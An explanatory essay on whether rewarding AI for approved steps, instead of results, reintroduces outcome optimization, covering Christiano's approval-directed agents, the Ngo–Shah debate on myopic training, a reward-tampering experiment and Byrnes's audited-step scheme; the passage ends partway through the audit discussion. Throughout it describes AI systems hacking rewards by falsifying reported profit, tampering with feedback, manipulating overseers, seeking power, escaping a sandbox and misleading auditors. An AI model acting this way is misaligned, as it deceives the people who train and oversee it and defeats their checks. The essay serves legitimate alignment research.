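# Does rewarding approved steps bring outcome optimization back in?

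## Rewarding steps and rewarding results

Process supervision trains an AI system by rewarding each step of its work according to how good it looks as a step. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, bases the reward on the final result. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Process supervision interests AI safety researchers because a system that is not rewarded for results should have less incentive to fake them. Critics reply that results still influence the training through the people who judge the steps and the developers who decide how the judging works.

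### An AI that runs a shop

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an AI to run it and raise profit. Once a week the AI looks at the stock, prices, orders and bank balance (the *state*) and takes one *action*, such as changing a price. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action given the state. In current systems the policy is usually a large neural network, and the rule is determined by the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *reward* is a number that arrives after an action. For now, it is the week's profit in pounds.

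In the first of three weeks, the AI could hold a clearance sale, which brings in money at once but leaves customers with little to buy later. Or it could pay a programmer to repair the checkout page, which costs money now but brings in more orders afterwards.

| First action | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance sale | 500 | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| Checkout repair | −200 | 600 | 600 | 1,000 |

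The last column gives the *action value*, or Q-function: the total future reward to expect after a given action in a given state, assuming the AI then carries on with its policy. Since the future is uncertain, the action value is really an average over the ways things might go. Designers often make later rewards count for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Q(state, action) = expected value of (r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …)

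With γ = 1, the repair scores £300 more than the sale. The two actions tie at a γ of about 0.78, and below that the sale scores higher. A designer can also cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. With a horizon of two weeks, the sale scores higher, by £600 to £400, and the repair overtakes it only at three weeks. *Myopic training* uses a horizon of one step (equivalently, γ = 0), so only an action's own immediate reward reinforces it.

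In the *inner loop* of training, updates change the model's weights in response to reward. This loop nearly always sits inside an *outer loop*, in which people or software compare models, reward schemes or training designs and keep the ones they prefer.

In the simplest version of outcome supervision, the shop's AI receives one reward at the end of the three weeks, equal to the profit that the accounting software reports. The AI then has to learn by trial and error which earlier actions raised that profit. Much of the method's appeal is that the owner does not need to understand why a checkout repair raises profit. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chip layouts, which a system can optimize for power consumption and area without the detailed expert knowledge that supervising the design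 process would take.

Under process supervision, the owner becomes an *overseer*, who reads each action the AI proposes and gives it a score, say from 0 to 1. That score is the owner's *approval*. It is foresight approval if the owner gives it before seeing the action's consequences, and hindsight approval if the owner gives it after. The overseer may also be a person with tools, including other AI systems. What counts as a step depends on the task. For a language model doing mathematics, Uesato and colleagues treat each line of the written solution as an action, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines process supervision as feedback on every step in a chain of reasoning.

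Scoring steps does not by itself make training myopic. If the owner scores every action but training adds up the scores over three weeks, the AI gains from an early action that makes the owner score more generously later. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, who worked on a 2025 training method called MONA, treat the source of the feedback and the length of the horizon as largely separate choices. The safety argument below depends on both step scores and a short horizon.

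### Why reward steps at all

The outcome reward tracks reported profit, which can rise even when the shop makes no more money. Suppose that in week 1 the AI asks for administrator rights to the accounting software, giving the plausible reason that this will save the owner some typing. In week 3 it moves the suppliers' invoices into the following month, and reported profit jumps. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designer would reject. It is a *multi-step* case because the AI needs the access to move the invoices, and the access alone doesn't raise the reward. Outcome supervision reinforces both actions together, and nothing corrects this if the owner never discovers the trick.

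With step scores and a one-step horizon, the AI's reward for requesting administrator rights is the owner's rating of that request, and the figure at the end of week 3 doesn't change it. The AI may still find the trick by chance or already know how to do it, but training gives it no reason to set up a false measurement later.

Uesato and colleagues make this argument about an assistant that deals repeatedly with the same users. If training maximizes the users' total satisfaction, the assistant may push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, later changes in their preferences do not affect the reward for the actions that caused those changes. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the step ratings do not forbid such influence, but they no longer reward it. Keeping the outcome reward and penalizing tampering works only for tampering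 that people can detect, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a system had slowly shifted what its users want. A similar worry about gameable measurements motivates *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 manifesto from Ought, the research organization behind the research assistant Elicit.

Some evidence from a harmless setting suggests that models trained on outcomes can reach good results by bad steps. Uesato and colleagues trained language models on school mathematics problems. A model rewarded only for correct final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model that imitated human solutions step by step did about as well, with 22.3% wrong. Human raters then checked solutions whose final answers were correct, and found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal, and the ranges around those two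 figures overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Mathematics also suits outcome supervision, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other work, a bad step such as manipulating a customer may improve the result.

Under step rewards, the AI can still hack its reward by making a single proposal look better than it is, and a well-written paragraph may be enough to mislead the owner. Supporters expect tricks that fit inside one step to be smaller and easier to catch than tricks that span several.

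### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to a December 2014 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In it, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice, because Arthur relies on a prediction.

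An ideal goal-directed chess player makes good moves, whereas Arthur makes moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano accepted that the quality of Arthur's decisions therefore cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. But the Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can be far more capable than the actual Hugh, because he can spend hours on each decision, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play to explore next, and billions of small decisions that Hugh would endorse might add up to much better chess than Hugh's own. An approval-directed agent could also help oversee a more capable successor.

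Christiano hoped for a milder kind of failure. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to work against its users and hide the problem from them. But if Hugh is merely apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves carelessly, and somebody notices and fixes the problem. Christiano allowed an exception for cases where Hugh has approved of actions that conceal the mistake.

Hugh was still meant to consider consequences. Christiano's rule was that if Hugh expects one action to have better consequences than another, he should rate it higher. But Christiano warned against applying the rule crudely. In his example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and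 staying off the bridge has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano proposed two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can reward crossing only when Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, or he can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each possible outcome would be. If a collapse rates 0, a safe crossing 1 and needless caution 0.995, then caution has the higher expected rating and Arthur stays off the bridge.

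So expected results were part of approval from the beginning. Christiano conceded that in ordinary programming he very often decides what a function should do next by asking what he wants the end result to be. He claimed that asking which *action* an owner would approve of may be more robust than asking which *outcome* they would approve of, even where the answer to the first question relies on the second. He was also content for the imagined Hugh to use hindsight, but some of his successors disagree. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) pairs one-step training with approval that must not depend on what the action actually led to.

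### The objection in two forms

The shop's owner presumably considers repairing the checkout a good step because the owner expects it to make money. Suppose the owner forecasts £1,000 from the repair and £700 from the sale, and turns those forecasts into scores. Training with a horizon of one step will now favour the repair, just as training on real profits with a horizon of three weeks would have done. Long-term results now enter through the owner's forecast instead of the training algorithm. The first form of the objection is therefore that the overseer approves a step because they expect it to end well, so the AI learns to do what leads to good results, or at least to results that the overseer expects and likes. Uesato and colleagues noted that a person rating intermediate steps may be judging the steps themselves or may be relying on a judgement of where the steps lead.

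Their instructions to raters show how naturally this happens. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The second criterion depends on where the step leads, and it is hard to imagine a useful definition of a mistake that ignored this entirely.

Defenders can answer that the invoice trick affects forecasts and results differently. The trick works on the accounting software even if no one has thought of it. It works on an owner who is forecasting profit only if the owner foresees a higher reported profit and is pleased by it, or if the AI can make the request for access look profitable for some other reason.

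The second form of the objection concerns developers and could hold even if every overseer judged each step purely as a step, without regard to results. A chain of shops might write five handbooks for scoring its AI's actions, try each in a different branch, and adopt the one whose branch reports the highest profit. No weight update would use profit, but if one handbook was lax about access to the accounts and this raised that branch's reported profit above the others', the chain would adopt the lax handbook. Commenting on Ought's manifesto, a reader made the general point that whoever maintains a process-based system will face strong pressure to optimize the whole system for the outcome metric.

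Researchers ordinarily do something like this. In all their reinforcement learning runs, including the one that rewarded individual steps, Uesato and colleagues trained for five rounds and kept the model with the fewest wrong final answers. OpenAI supported process supervision by reporting that it performed better "even when judged by outcomes". That is a good reason to adopt it, but a developer who adopts it for that reason has chosen a process by its results.

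### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about whether outcome optimization comes back are often answering different questions. One question is what training rewards. In the shop, that depends on what the owner bases the scores on and how many weeks of scores count towards each action. Reading the code may not be enough to answer this, because the instructions given to the overseer matter as much as the algorithm.

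Another question is what the model comes to want. An AI that has earned high approval for profitable steps might end up caring about approval, profit, or something else that went along with both in training. *Goal misgeneralization* is when a model learns a goal that fits its training rewards but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Christiano warned that agents which maximize approval in tests need not do so in general, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans don't reliably pursue it. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, explains how a short horizon could leave long-term wants in place. An overseer's beliefs about the future are related to the actual future, so a model that cares about the future will tend to do well at the next review, and training will then do little to remove that concern. Joe Carlsmith likewise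 thinks that short training episodes make long-term goals more likely if they aim to induce long-term optimization. Observing the model in training may not reveal what it wants, since, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

The remaining question is what the whole development effort selects for, including the outer loop. The amount of selection matters as well as its direction. A single choice among five handbooks can carry at most about 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of five) about what raises reported profit, which is very little compared with thousands of weight updates. A company that repeats the choice every month for years applies much more selection. The answers to these questions can also differ. A one-step reward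 could produce a model with long-term aims, and a company could select a model for its profits even if the model has no such aims.

Seven cases bear on these questions. Two are disputes, one from 2020 about an overseer who scores actions by their predicted consequences and one from 2023 about an AI whose proposals people audit one at a time. Two are sets of experiments with approval rewards, one with language models that process loan applications and one with a simple agent that pushes boxes in view of a camera. The other three are a math training method that computes step labels from final answers, an experiment that selects among short-sighted learners by their scores, and the policy Ought followed in designing its research assistant.

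## An overseer who scores actions by predicted consequences: the 2020 dispute over myopic training

If the owner of the online shop scores actions by their forecast profit, one-step training favours the same action as ordinary training on profits. In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued more generally that overseers who want a capable agent will have to score actions by their predicted consequences. Predicting consequences is far harder than recognizing a good result, and Ngo had found no clear safety benefit to justify the difficulty. The most persistent defender of myopic training in the discussion that followed was Rohin Shah, later the senior author on MONA with Farquhar and colleagues. The alignment researchers Alex Turner, Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski also replied.

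### From reward to approval and back

Ngo wrote the overseer's foresight approval as M(s, a), the score for taking action a in state s, and used a berry-collecting agent as an example. A two-step version with γ = 0.9 shows how the argument works. At the first step the agent can pick berries, which yields 1 berry now and leaves 1 to pick at the second step. Or it can fence off the field, which yields nothing now but keeps everyone else out, so that the agent picks 5 at the second step.

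| First action | Berries now | Berries at second step | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick berries | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Fence off the field | 0 | 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

Ordinary training on the berry count has a horizon of two steps here, so it favours the fence. Suppose an overseer with perfect foresight uses the action values as approval, giving 1.9 to picking and 4.5 to the fence. One-step training compares only those two scores, so it also favours the fence. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that if the approval is an ideal forecast of everything that follows, one-step training on immediate reward plus approval produces an optimal policy for the original task. They offered this theorem as reassurance that their method need not reduce performance. Ngo had earlier used the same mathematics to ask what benefit the method offers.

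He also ran the argument backwards. However an overseer arrives at the scores, there is some reward for which those scores are the optimal action values. An optimal action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Putting M in place of Q and rearranging gives

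R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

In the berry field, nothing follows the second step, so the reward there equals the approval, which is 1 after picking and 5 after fencing. For the first step, the formula gives 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1 for picking and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 for fencing, which are the original berry counts. This works for any set of scores, because ordinary training adds back exactly the future value that the formula subtracts.

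Ngo concluded that a short horizon in training gives little reason to expect an agent that ignores the long term. An agent under one-step training benefits from planning how to reach states with high reward, just as an agent under ordinary training does, because it has to work out which action has the highest action value in order to earn the highest score. Shah accepted this and called it the key point of the essay. A later essay, *Open Problems with Myopia*, likewise separates myopic training from myopic *cognition*, meaning short-sighted thinking, and warns that the training does not suffice to produce the cognition. It also argues that myopic training can fail to rule out deception in several ways, even though a deceptive agent gives up reward now for reward later.

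### Where the equivalence stops

Whether the two kinds of training agree depends on how well the overseer predicts consequences. Suppose the overseer expects the fence to bring only 2 berries at the second step. The fence then scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so one-step training teaches the agent to pick berries, while ordinary training on the real berry count still teaches it to build the fence. Ngo's formula can also turn the mistaken score into a reward. If the overseer sees the full field at the second step and correctly scores it 5, the reward for fencing is 1.8 − 4.5 = −2.7, and ordinary training on that reward repeats the overseer's mistake. An equivalent reward therefore always exists, but it may differ from the one a designer would have written.

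Disapproval makes the gap wider. An overseer who thinks the fence is unfair to the neighbours might score it −1. The equivalent reward is then −1 − 4.5 = −5.5. This reward penalises the act of fencing instead of counting berries, and the penalty is large enough to cancel all the berries the fence would later bring. A designer who wanted to set this penalty directly would need to know how much the fence would be worth. With a penalty of only 2, the fence has an action value of 2.5 and still beats picking. If the fence would bring 50 berries, the equivalent reward becomes −46, whereas the overseer's score can stay at −1. Ngo acknowledged that deriving the reward is not always straightforward, for instance when there are too many possible actions to check, but he expected that anyone able to calculate good approval scores could still find a very nearly equivalent reward.

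He also said explicitly that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence its own feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, including Ngo, studied that situation in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Their agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world, where small apples were worth 1 and a large one behind a door was worth 10. Feedback reached the agent through pairs of blocks whose distance apart encoded a number, so the agent could change its score by moving a block. To produce the approval scores, the researchers first trained a network to estimate action values in a version of the world with secure feedback. An action's score was its estimated value minus the average over the available actions, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Without tampering, one-step training on these scores and ordinary training on the true rewards should have led to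 much the same behaviour.

When tampering was possible, the two differed. The researchers counted an episode as involving tampering if the number the agent received was ever more than 10 away from the true number.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| One-step approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
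| Ordinary training with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that some disturbance of the blocks happens by accident. The one-step agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they did not go looking for one. This fits Ngo's expectation that a far-sighted learner will head for a chance to inflate its score from many steps away, while a one-step learner will learn only to take the chance when it is within reach. Uesato and colleagues removed most of the remaining tampering by asking for approval of a second, independently chosen action instead of the one the agent had just taken, which cut the rates to 12% for Q-learning and 6% for policy gradients. They averaged only two training runs for most agents, and they cautioned that whether a short horizon is enough elsewhere depends on how much a single action can do.

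Ngo did not think this advantage mattered much in practice. He argued that even basic precautions by developers make the training code difficult to change, and that an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to do it. An agent that did tamper would probably do so because it already wanted to, and Ngo thought safety work should prevent that intention from forming. His argument about difficulty doesn't fit the apple world, where the blocks were in plain view, so the experiment measures an incentive and gives little evidence of how often real systems would find an opportunity. Opportunities have since become easier to find. By 2025, Farquhar and colleagues could cite several demonstrations of reward tampering and related behaviour in language models.

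### The novelist's dilemma

Scoring actions by their predicted consequences has drawbacks even when nobody tampers. Ngo's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its developers could reward it for winning and leave it to discover which moves won. An overseer who had to approve each move would have needed to understand the strengths of those moves before the program learned them, and Ngo guessed that this would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades. Ordinary training also lets an overseer postpone judgement. If an agent sends an email and the overseer can't tell whether it was good, the overseer can give it 0 for now and reward the agent once a reply makes this clear. Training then credits the email for the later reward.

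Ngo argued that accepting this handicap would not stop agents from manipulating their overseers. Ngo's example is an agent in training to write bestselling novels, which submits one paragraph at a time on the assumption that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a sequence of paragraphs that make up a good novel and together also contain propaganda in favour of AI. To judge how good a start the first paragraph is, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it contains the propaganda, which sways the overseer slightly and raises the paragraph's score a little. Training then reinforces the thinking that produced the plan, before anyone has read the actual second paragraph.

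Predicting that the book will contain propaganda, without predicting its wording, may not be enough. The propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell, so the overseer would have to analyse it closely enough to judge its effect on readers. The overseer also can't just avoid whatever is manipulative, because an overseer who could recognize manipulation in advance would not need a short horizon for protection. If the overseer's predictions are too vague to include the propaganda, Ngo argued, they are also too vague for the overseer to reward any other plan that depends on equally fine details. For example, an agent that builds rockets has to make particular nuts and bolts months before they are needed, and an overseer who can't foresee the need won't reward the agent for making them. Ngo allowed that some predictions might be precise enough for rockets and too imprecise for manipulation,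 but he thought it unlikely, since engineering usually tolerates less error than persuasion.

The dilemma is weaker if overseers can judge a plan without predicting it in full. An overseer might approve of an unusual bolt because the agent's drawings show where it goes. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that evaluating a plan is easier than devising and executing one, and they allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it. They also acknowledge that the explanation gives the agent a new way to mislead the overseer within a single step. The overseer at least has the misleading material in front of them when they score the action.

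### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah first agreed that if people could specify rewards correctly, making them give approval instead would be a significant handicap. He also agreed that anyone who could give perfect approval could give perfect rewards, at least where the agent has few actions to choose from. He defended approval for cases where the feedback contains mistakes, arguing that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best-scoring result, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

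Shah thought that most simple rewards encourage an agent to acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Approval almost never does this unless the overseer thinks that acquiring those things is right. In his example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each manoeuvre would not have approved of driving in circles.

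Some simple arithmetic supports his position. Suppose a reward is 0.1 too high at every step of a very long task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the errors add up to 1 in the action value, and with γ = 0.99 they add up to 10. If an approval score is 0.1 too high under one-step training, the error stays at 0.1 because later scores are not added to it.

Ngo replied that this compares rewards that produce the behaviour people want with approval functions that don't. If the overseer approves of actions they expect to lead to more berries, and their predictions are right, the agent learns to acquire resources just as it would under a reward for berries. Many approval functions may never encourage acquiring resources, but that doesn't help if none of them captures the capable behaviour people want. Shah answered that an overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the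 world to get berries. Ngo thought an equally watchful person could add a penalty for this to the reward.

He also questioned the word "small". One mistake in the *process* that generates approval, such as a false belief about what fences do, can distort the scores in many states. The arithmetic above doesn't account for this, because it takes the size of the error in each score as given.

Each of them was right about part of the fence example. As Ngo said, the score of −1 and the reward of −5.5 lead to the same behaviour, and a person who notices the fence can in principle supply either. But the overseer only has to recognize a bad proposal when it comes up, while the designer of a reward has to set a penalty that outweighs everything the agent will gain from the fence. Shah thought people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards, and he cited COACH, a method for training agents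 with human feedback. Ngo suspected that this holds for tasks where people already know what the agent should do, but not for agents that are supposed to find new strategies. He thought one-step training might be useful as a commitment that forces overseers to keep watching, though he doubted that anyone would want to accept that burden.

### How many approvals make a takeover?

Turner argued that the equivalence proves too much. If M is filled with random numbers between 0 and 1, Ngo's formula still produces a reward for which following those numbers is optimal, yet nobody would conclude that an agent with random scores seeks power. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so finding an equivalent reward can't show that a policy is dangerous. An argument that it is dangerous has to use facts about how the overseer arrives at the scores.

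Turner also noted that the equivalence requires a reward that can depend on the act as well as its result, as Ngo's can. Many approval functions match no reward that depends on results alone. Suppose two paths lead the agent to the same spot with the same berries, and the overseer approves of the footpath but disapproves of a shortcut through a garden, even though the shortcut leaves no trace. A reward based only on the resulting state gives both paths the same value, so it cannot reproduce the overseer's preference. Approval therefore need not amount to outcome supervision, even though it always has an equivalent reward in Ngo's sense.

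Turner's other argument concerned the number of judgements involved. He compared an AI that maximizes an imperfect measure of whether he has a fun day with one that maximizes his approval of its actions, where he approves of those he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. If the first were a perfect maximizer, it would take over the world to secure a high score on its measure. The second would need Turner's approval at every step, so its policy would be dangerous only if many more or less independent judgements combined to make it so.

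Ngo denied that the judgements are independent, because they all rest on the same forecast of fun. If a takeover needs 20 approvals and each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of getting all 20 is about one in a million, but it rises to one in two if they all depend on a single belief that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Real overseers presumably fall somewhere between the two, and neither side offered evidence about where.

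Turner then asked why an agent that manipulates its overseer should seek power in particular. Ngo answered that a competitive agent needs an overseer who rewards progress towards valuable states, and power is a way to reach them. Turner realized that he had been thinking about short-sighted cognition while Ngo was writing about short-sighted training. He suggested that their remaining disagreement was probably about Ngo's claim that a reward can penalize unauthorized power-seeking as effectively as an overseer can refuse to approve it. Turner still expected that maximizing approval might lead to short-term manipulation but not to a long-term search for power. He was less sure about real training, which does not produce perfect maximizers, and he thought that agents with one-step training might acquire power-seeking goals there too.

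### Approval after watching the whole trajectory

Shah responded to the objection that approval is a handicap by proposing that the overseer score each action after the agent has finished the task and the overseer has seen everything that happened. Ngo called this *semi-myopia* because the training still has a horizon of one step, while the scores depend on actual consequences. This form of hindsight approval spares the overseer most of the forecasting.

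Ngo objected that scoring actions after seeing their results also gives up the protection against manipulation. Suppose the agent builds a fence and, hidden behind it, pads its basket with stones so that a harvest of 1 looks like 5. An overseer who scores the fence in advance, expecting a harvest of 1, gives it 0.9, and the agent learns to pick berries instead. An overseer who waits to see the basket gives the fence 4.5, so training reinforces the step that made the trick possible. In the general case Ngo described, a series of actions manipulates the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful, and the overseer then gives every action in the series a high score. Ordinary training would have credited the same actions, so the short horizon makes no difference.

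Shah responded that rewards go wrong in many ways besides manipulation, and that an overseer who fears a manipulative plan of a certain length should score the actions before the plan can finish. Ngo pointed out that Shah could not then rely on the full trajectory to answer the charge that myopic training is a handicap. Waiting gives the overseer more evidence, but it also gives the agent time to stage that evidence.

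Part of this exchange was a misunderstanding, which Ngo acknowledged and corrected in the essay. He had conflated two ways of using later events. An overseer may revise the score of an earlier action after seeing what it led to, or may reward the later event and rely on training to assign credit to the earlier action, as in the email case. Shah observed that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use rewards until the trajectory ends, so people could give either kind of feedback then, and that a fair comparison should give both kinds of overseer the same information. Ngo agreed that semi-myopia makes approval less of a handicap and thought it worth exploring, despite the greater exposure to manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues later tested this kind of approval on loan applications, using a frozen model to replay outcomes.

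### Imitation, and what "myopic" ought to mean

Hubinger thought Ngo's argument about manipulation had missed a case. He had in mind *iterated amplification*, a proposal for building a strong overseer by letting a person split a hard question into parts and pass them to copies of the current model. Its ideal limit is called HCH, an imaginary person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. One version of iterated amplification trains the model to win the overseer's approval. In the version Hubinger favoured, the overseer works out its own answer, and training brings the model's answer closer to it.

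A model trained by imitation gains nothing from following the novelist's plan. The overseer writes its own next paragraph, and the model's score depends on how closely its paragraph matches. The overseer doesn't have to judge where the model's paragraph is heading, so it has no reason to imagine the rest of the model's book. In Ngo's notation, imitation is still a kind of approval, with M measuring closeness to the overseer's own choice, so his formula still yields an equivalent reward. But his claim that the overseer must forecast the model's future behaviour no longer applies. Ngo called this a reasonable point and added a note about it to the essay, though he did not expect imitation to be competitive with other ways of training.

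Shah noted that HCH presumably chooses its actions because it thinks they serve long-term goals. Results therefore still shape what the model learns to do, through the overseer's own choices of action. Ngo asked what in the training would favour a model that thinks "do what HCH would do here" over one that simply pursues HCH's goal. Hubinger agreed that the difference matters. A model secretly trying to minimise its total error over many steps might give simpler answers now to make its later answers easier to match. He cared more about short-sighted thinking than short-sighted training because he hoped such thinking would prevent models from deceiving their trainers. He thought far-sighted training could plausibly produce it too.

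By this stage the participants were using "myopic" in several senses. Hubinger listed three: a discount factor of 0, a discount factor of 0 plus no cooperation with the agent's own past self, and training in which no human looks at the model's output. Demski thought that surface features of the training would not settle whether an agent was myopic. One can train a far-sighted agent by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates action values directly, or train a second agent to copy the first with a horizon of one step. Demski saw no significant difference between the results. The first agent might learn to build things that help it fool its judge later, and the second would copy that too. A berry-collecting agent that depends on a person's approval is different, because the person won't approve of building such things.

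Demski therefore proposed to start from Shah's claim and work back to a definition. Training should count as myopic if small errors in the scores are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. He tested this idea on imitation of HCH, assuming that HCH is trustworthy. Independent errors in the answers to different questions do little harm. But if a wrong conclusion about human values spreads through the tree of copies and affects many other answers, the training is as dangerous as ordinary reinforcement learning. This is close to Ngo's complaint about errors in the process that generates approval, and it makes Shah's claim depend on how the overseer's mistakes are connected. Demski admitted he did not know how to turn the idea into a definition of myopic training.

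### Can an overseer judge a step without forecasting?

Shah eventually summed up the disagreement as whether people can approve of actions without estimating how good the consequences will be. He thought they mostly do, following habits and rules they have learned over time and predicting consequences only when something new comes up. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, for example, and Shah doubted that they reach this verdict by comparing outcomes. Ngo thought that people judge by outcomes by default.

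Shah's example is most convincing when the overseer rejects an action. An overseer who follows a rule against taking over common land can reject the fence, whatever the consequences. It is harder to see how an overseer could use habits and rules to judge which of several acceptable but unfamiliar plans will work, and the overseer has to distinguish between those plans to train an agent that finds new strategies.

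Much therefore depends on whether the overseer is more capable than the agent. Shah conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences, and that short horizons would then have little if any advantage. But he expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, thanks to amplification or *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The agent would still be worth training because it is faster than the overseer. Ngo said that he too had mainly been considering overseers of this kind, and broadly agreed about where the disagreement lay. He thought the answer would depend on what happens during amplification, and left that question for later.

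In 2025, Farquhar, Shah and colleagues accepted part of Ngo's argument about the drawbacks of myopic training. They also use AlphaGo as an example, and say that its "Move 37", which baffled expert players at the time, would be difficult or impossible to achieve with their method, MONA. They describe an extreme case in which the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment, observes the final reward and repeats the calculation that ordinary training would have made. They write that MONA is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no benefit. They defend approval from an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without watching what the agent does next, so that an action scores well only if the overseer can see why it would help.

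## An AI whose proposals are audited one step at a time

The 2020 dispute concerned short horizons in general. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a specific way to use one. He imagined a company that expects to build world-transforming AI within a year and must make it safe with existing methods. One of his suggestions was to train an AI to produce plans that look good to people. Its reward depends on whether a plan makes sense to them, and rarely or never on how well the plan works.

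*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, by Steven Byrnes, fills in the details of Karnofsky's idea. The AI's thinking can stay hidden, and the protection comes from limits on what the training signal can reach. Byrnes had first assumed that safety was supposed to come from people being able to read the AI's steps. That seemed to him almost a trick, because each printed step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody sees. He learned that he had misunderstood the idea in a 7,000-word exchange of comments before he wrote the post. He later found the idea very similar, if not identical, to the MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues.

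### Thinking in a box

Suppose the AI's project is to design an aeroplane. It thinks for a limited time, say five hours, inside a "box", which is a computer with a scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet but no way to send data out or talk to anyone. Then it prints one proposed action, such as an email to a company that makes bolts. A person or a simple script carries it out, and the AI goes back into the box to think about the next one.

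Occasionally, the company pauses the project just after the AI has printed a proposal. Before anyone carries out the proposal, an auditor scores how reasonable it looks, perhaps by running the AI's thinking several times and comparing the results. The company then uses the score to train the model, but only on the thinking the AI has done since its previous action was completed. Training treats everything earlier, including emails already sent and the replies to them, as fixed. The AI receives no other training signal.

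The audits train the AI, but they don't screen most of its actions. If the company audits one proposal in a hundred, the other ninety-nine go ahead unread. The AI can therefore work in the outside world at its own pace, but the safety of its unread proposals depends on what the audits have taught it.

### Why unnoticed tricks earn nothing

Byrnes intends the scheme to prevent one failure, in which an AI does something slightly harmful that gains it money, influence or computing power, and nobody notices. The action helps the project, so training reinforces the behaviour, and over time the AI does similar things more boldly and skilfully.

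Suppose the email to the bolt company contains some flattery that leads a clerk to reveal a rival's confidential test results. Under outcome supervision, the AI will learn to write more such emails if they lead to better aeroplanes, even if no one at the company ever finds out why they help. Under step audits, the auditor scores the email before the clerk has read it. If the auditor sees only a polite email, the flattery doesn't raise the score, however much the clerk would have revealed. If the step isn't audited, the clerk may supply the results, which may improve the AI's next proposal. But a high score for that proposal reinforces only the thinking that went into it, not the earlier flattery.

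The auditor still cares about results, so they can reward the flattery if they notice it and like where it will lead. An open request for more computing power will score well if the auditor agrees that the design needs it. So the audits can reinforce power-seeking whose benefits the auditor foresees and welcomes, though they remove the reinforcement that comes from benefits nobody foresaw. Ngo's equivalence between approval and reward doesn't contradict this, because the reward that matches the auditor's scores also leaves out whatever the auditor failed to foresee.

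Outcomes might still influence training, though more slowly, through the auditor's experience. An auditor who has seen several projects with friendly emails finish early may start scoring friendly emails higher without knowing why they work. The limits on training updates don't prevent this, but a person generalizing from a few projects exerts much weaker pressure than an algorithm that adjusts the model after every project.

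The AI might also gradually learn to break out of the box. It would first have to get out slightly by accident, score better because it had internet access, and so become more inclined to do it again. Byrnes finds this far-fetched and thinks ordinary computer security could prevent it. He thinks an AI that is already trying to escape would be much harder to contain, but the audits are not meant to solve that problem.

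### Fooling an auditor and seizing resources

The score depends on how a proposal looks, so the audits train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects the AI to begin by explaining why it wants to take a step, which is useful. The explanations would then become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually outright disinformation wherever the auditor can't check them.

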